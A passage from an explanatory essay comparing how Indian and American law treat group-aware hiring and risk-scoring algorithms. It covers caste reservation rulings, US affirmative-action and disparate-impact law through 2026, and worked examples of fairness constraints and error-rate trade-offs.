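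An audit, however, needs the caste of only a sample of people. By the formula for estimating several groups' rates at once, measuring the four reserved categories and the general category to within five percentage points takes about 1,060 people from each, or 5,300 in all. An independent body could ask a random sample of applicants for their caste, keep the answers from the operator and destroy them after publishing the totals. The main difficulty would be refusals. People who have hidden their caste to avoid hostility are unlikely to disclose it to a stranger, and the system may treat them differently from those who answer.

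## Group-aware algorithms under Indian and American law

Suppose a government department has 100 clerical posts to fill. A model trained on the records of past employees ranks the applicants by how well it predicts each would do the job. The department requires that at least 15 of the posts go to a historically excluded group, the Scheduled Castes in India or Black applicants in the United States. An Indian department that met the usual conditions could use this system, but an American one almost certainly could not.

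### Public and private employers in India

The Constitution lets an Indian department reserve the 15 posts if it has evidence of under-representation and stays within the ceiling. The department would also have to settle its ranking method early. In *Tej Prakash Pathak v. Rajasthan High Court* (2024), a five-judge Supreme Court bench held that an employer cannot change the eligibility criteria midway through recruitment unless the rules or the advertisement allow it. Adding an input to the model after seeing who had applied would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

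The quota takes effect after the scoring, so a fairness method that raised Scheduled Caste applicants' scores would also change who wins the open posts. Central government rules address a similar problem by limiting candidates who used a relaxed standard, such as a higher age limit, to the reserved posts. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Deepa E.V. v. Union of India* (2017). By the same logic, an applicant whose score the program had raised could not take an open post, so the department would still need an unadjusted ranking to fill those posts.

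A private company has far more freedom, because the constitutional guarantees of equality mostly bind the State. No national law makes private employers reserve jobs by caste, and no general statute forbids caste discrimination in private hiring. The Code on Wages, in force since November 2025, forbids gender discrimination in recruitment, and other laws give some protection to disabled and transgender people. The Protection of Civil Rights Act 1955 makes it a crime to keep someone out of a job because of untouchability, but its focus on individuals makes it poorly suited to dealing with a gap in a model's selection rates between groups. An Indian company could therefore add a minimum share for SC applicants to its hiring model, or use a model that selects hardly any of them, with little legal risk.

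Parliament has extended quotas to private education. Articles 15(5) and 15(6) let the State reserve seats in private colleges, and the Right to Education Act 2009 reserves places in private schools. States have also tried to reserve private jobs, but on the basis of residence rather than caste. Haryana reserved 75 per cent of lower-paid private jobs for local people, but the High Court struck the law down in 2023.

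### Indirect discrimination: Nitisha (2021)

A model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), India's Supreme Court held that the Constitution's equality guarantees cover such indirect discrimination. The army had long refused women officers permanent commissions. After losing an earlier case, it assessed them under rules that looked neutral, and many failed.

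One rule required top medical fitness. Men had met this standard in their fifth or tenth year of service, but many of the women were now over 40. The assessment also relied on old confidential reports, written by people who knew that the women's grades could not lead to a permanent career. Finally, each woman had to match the lowest-ranked man who had won a permanent post from the corresponding intake.

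Justice Chandrachud adopted a two-step test from Canada. A claimant must show that a rule affects a group disproportionately, and that it reinforces or worsens the group's existing disadvantage. Intent is irrelevant, and the Court set no numerical threshold like America's four-fifths rule. It ordered the army to apply the medical standard as of the fifth or tenth year of service and to drop the comparison with the lowest-ranked man. Women who had scored at least 60 per cent would get permanent posts if they met the medical and disciplinary conditions.

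The confidential reports are the closest parallel to machine learning. A model trained on them would have learned to predict low grades for women, and could have done so without data on sex if, for example, women's postings differed from men's. After *Nitisha*, an SC applicant could challenge the department's ranking model on similar grounds. The remedy would probably be a better model, because the Court corrected the criteria and did not order a quota.

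The American Constitution protects less against unintended discriminatory effects than the Indian Constitution does. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police challenged a verbal test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. Nguyen and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's ruling that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant" but does not by itself prove unconstitutional discrimination. American protection against unintended effects therefore depends mainly on statutes, which are easier to weaken than constitutional rights.

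### Indian rules on AI

India's main AI policy documents do not address quotas. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, published principles for responsible AI in 2021 that include equality and non-discrimination. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, issued a voluntary procedure in 2023 for testing AI systems for bias. The electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list fairness among their principles and rely mostly on existing laws. For public recruiters, those laws include court rulings on reservation.

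Leaving quotas to general law is reasonable, since a department must fill its Scheduled Caste posts whatever software it uses. But the documents also don't specify how an agency should test a model for effects on a particular caste. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 doesn't help either. A 2019 bill had classed caste as sensitive data with extra protection, but the Act dropped the sensitive data category.

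### The same system in an American agency

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, that the programmes relied on stereotypes, and that they had no end point. The department's minimum share of 15 posts is easy to measure, but whenever it moves a post to one applicant, another loses that post because of race. The ruling concerned universities, but according to HR Dive (2026), lawyers immediately expected it to make employers cautious too.

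A more specific obstacle is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The Indian procedure almost always produces different cut-offs for different groups. Courts have not settled whether a model's prediction counts as an employment test, but a department would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group face no higher burden of proof, so a white applicant who lost a post could sue on the same terms as anyone else.

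Ho and Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that most fairness methods would meet the same objection. They compared these methods to a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Lowering a group's cut-off until true-positive rates match has the same effect as adding points to its members' scores. In a companion case, the Court allowed Michigan's law school to consider race as part of an unquantified judgement of each applicant. An algorithm cannot do this, because any weight it gives to race is a number. The 2023 ruling largely removed that option for human admissions officers as well.

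Ho and Xiang also reject the defence that race would be only one input among many, because Michigan's admissions system had also counted grades, test scores and athletics and was still struck down. They worry that legal risk will deter agencies from looking for bias at all.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that courts should ask whether a use of race is discrimination before asking whether affirmative-action law excuses it. Employers are already allowed to collect racial data and try to widen their pool of applicants. Designers who notice that their training data contain few Black employees may gather more data on them, or may change what the model predicts if the original target reflected supervisors' bias. Equally accurate models can choose different people, so nobody is entitled to the results of one particular model.

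Pauline Kim's argument is convincing while a model is still in development, but weaker once applicants can see a result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion test because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated against those who had done well. The argument also does little to support a minimum share, because group membership then decides who gets the last few posts. Kim accepts that some methods are probably unlawful and that using race when the model makes its predictions is legally uncertain.

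The position that allows the most numerical adjustment draws on government contracting, where some public bodies have given minority-owned firms a price advantage or set targets for their share of contracts. Courts accepted such programmes only when there was strong evidence that the public body had itself discriminated or had taken part in a discriminatory market. Ho and Xiang argue from these cases that a designer may correct a model to the extent that the institution's own past discrimination distorted it. Law professor Jason Bent reaches a related conclusion from employment law, which allows employers to adopt some voluntary affirmative action plans.

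The ten-applicant example shows that who is selected can depend on who caused the bias. Suppose the exam understates the ability of OBC and SC applicants by 10 marks, 4 because of biased examiners and 6 because of poor schools. An employer responsible only for its examiners could add 4 marks. Farid would then have 83 and overtake Esha, but Gita, with 80, would still miss out. Adding all 10 marks would select both Farid and Gita, giving the same five people as the Indian quota. Reservation does not require the employer to have caused the disadvantage, so an Indian department need not work out how many of the 10 marks each cause accounts for.

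American courts have long restricted race-based contracting. In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that 30 per cent of subcontracting go to minority firms. The city had compared minority firms' share of contracts with the minority share of its population, when it should have used the minority share of qualified firms. The 2023 admissions ruling still allowed race-based remedies for specific, identified past discrimination, but contracting programmes have since shrunk. A federal court stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, and in October 2025 the Transportation Department dropped similar presumptions. The remedial argument is still available in principle, but few public bodies are likely to have the evidence or the will to use it.

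### Disparate impact since 2025

American law also lets applicants challenge a selection method that excludes one group more than others, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim, called *disparate impact*, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, the employer must show that the method is job-related and necessary to the business. Applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

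In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then directed its staff to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. It also ended the rules' requirement that programmes with a history of discrimination take "affirmative action", as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) notes. Four other departments followed by early July 2026, and the Education Department followed later that month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

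On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. In its view, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, while claimants must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and propose an alternative that works equally well. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from its hiring regulations.

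The EEOC's own withdrawal of those guidelines went to the White House for review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency was close to acting. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer use reliance on that guidance as a defense, according to the law firm Littler. The Supreme Court decisions that permit some voluntary plans remain in force.

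None of this changed Title VII. Applicants can still sue, states can enforce their own laws, and courts need not accept the Justice Department's reading, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out. Agencies still expect funded bodies to retain racial data, and say that an unexplained gap may help prove intentional discrimination. A disparate-impact case heading to the Supreme Court could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

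In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows argues that the old question of whether a test measures what the job requires applies equally well to hiring software.

The department with 100 posts cannot safely reserve 15 of them, and it may still have to defend a model that selects too few Black applicants. Its safest course is to train many models before recruitment, keep those that predict performance equally well and choose one with a smaller racial gap. Even the Justice Department's opinion is compatible with this, because it treats an equally effective alternative as grounds for a claim. A department that picked the model for its racial results could still face a lawsuit, but it would have a much better defence than one that moved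 posts between applicants.

### When the model may not use the group

Computer scientists have tried to equalise results without using group membership when a decision is made. Many of their methods use membership only in training, to find weights on other inputs that bring the groups' selection rates together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed that a model trained this way still treats the groups differently, through inputs that correlate with membership.

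It also treats members of the same group differently. Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with a hiring model that rewarded long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women. The model therefore helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a more realistic version, in which a university equalises admission rates by favouring applicants from sub-fields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. A woman applying in machine learning would be worse off because few women choose that field.

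In a hypothetical example that illustrates the drawback, two groups each have 100 applicants, and a model can distinguish three kinds of record. An applicant's chance of success depends only on the record.

| Record | Chance of success | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Middling | 55% | 60 | 20 |
| Weak | 20% | 20 | 60 |

With no constraint, everyone with a strong or middling record gets one of the 120 places. The next table compares two ways of equalising the selection rates.

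| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | B applicants who lose a place | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 40 | n/a | 76 |
| Equal rates, group used | 60 | 60 | 0 | 69 |
| Equal rates, group hidden | 60 | 60 | 10 | 62 |

If the program may use group membership, it takes 20 places from A's middling applicants and gives them to weak applicants from B. A group-blind program can equalise acceptance rates only by favouring weak records over middling ones. It has to accept half of the applicants with each kind of record, so ten middling applicants from B lose their places and ten weak applicants from A get in. Both rules produce equal rates, but the group-blind rule accepts fewer people who succeed and harms some of those it is meant to help.

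Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, studied the same contrast for decisions with no fixed number of places, where a program accepts everyone whose predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold. They considered the most accurate possible model under each constraint, so their results do not depend on a particular training method. When the program may use group membership, a constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate or raises the advantaged group's. But the newly accepted members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to succeed than those already accepted, so the success rate among the group's accepted members can fall. As in the lending example, that could make the group look riskier later.

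When the group is hidden, a constraint can help or harm either group, or move both in the same direction. In the invented example, suppose the program accepts anyone with at least an even chance of success and places are unlimited. Without the constraint, it accepts 80 from A and 40 from B, as before. If it may use the group, the best way for the program to equalise the rates is to accept only 40 from A. Otherwise, its best option is to reject every middling record, which leaves 20 from each group. The constraint then halves B's acceptances because 20 of B's accepted candidates had records more typical of A. Yang and colleagues call such people "masked" candidates.

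This cannot happen to selection rates when the number of places is fixed and the program fills them all. If k is the number of places, N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of applicants, and D is A's selection rate minus B's, then B's rate is

(k − N(A) × D) / (N(A) + N(B)).

B's rate always rises as the gap D shrinks, in the example from 40 to 60 per cent as D falls from 0.4 to zero. Individual members of B can still lose places under the group-blind rule, but the group's total cannot fall. This protection applies to public recruitment and college admission but not to lending.

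### Scores that do not ration places

Indian quotas apply to a fixed number of posts filled by rank. Scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, are usually not used to fill a fixed number of places. Judges can release every defendant who is safe to release, because releasing one does not prevent them from releasing another. "Justified envy" has no clear meaning here because it depends on someone else holding a seat. There is also no total of which half must stay open, and no unfilled place to pass on.

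The comparison is awkward even where numbers are limited. A benefits office may have time to investigate only 100 claims a week, but people want to avoid being investigated, so setting a minimum share of investigations for a disadvantaged group would guarantee that group a burden. Pauline Kim similarly argues that affirmative-action law is a poor fit for efforts to reduce racial bias in criminal justice, because Black Americans are over-represented there.

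Debate about such scores has centred on errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Equal false-positive rates would require these two figures to match.

This conflicts with another reasonable aim, that a warning should be equally likely to be right whichever group a person belongs to. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 25 of 100 in another. A score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders. In the first group it flags 50 people and 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 25 people and 10 of them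 wrongly, which is 13 per cent of the 75 who would not.

Indian reservation law has no counterpart to equal error rates. Courts consider how many posts a group holds, who is eligible and in what order officials fill the seats, but not what fraction of a caste's capable applicants the exam rejected. The comparison with the law is therefore strongest for constraints that set minimum shares and much weaker for those that depend on who would have succeeded or offended.

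Other parts of Indian law apply to risk scores. A rule that disproportionately harms a caste could be indirect discrimination under *Nitisha*, but that test does not specify an error rate. In 2022, the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck the ration cards it had cancelled after computerised checks. This remedy corrects individual mistakes but does not compare groups.

In *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India* (2024), India's Supreme Court struck down prison rules that assigned work by caste and treated members of certain tribes as habitual offenders. It also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers. The deletion makes it harder for officials to sort prisoners by caste, but anyone auditing a risk score trained on prison records will need another source of caste data to compare its errors across castes.
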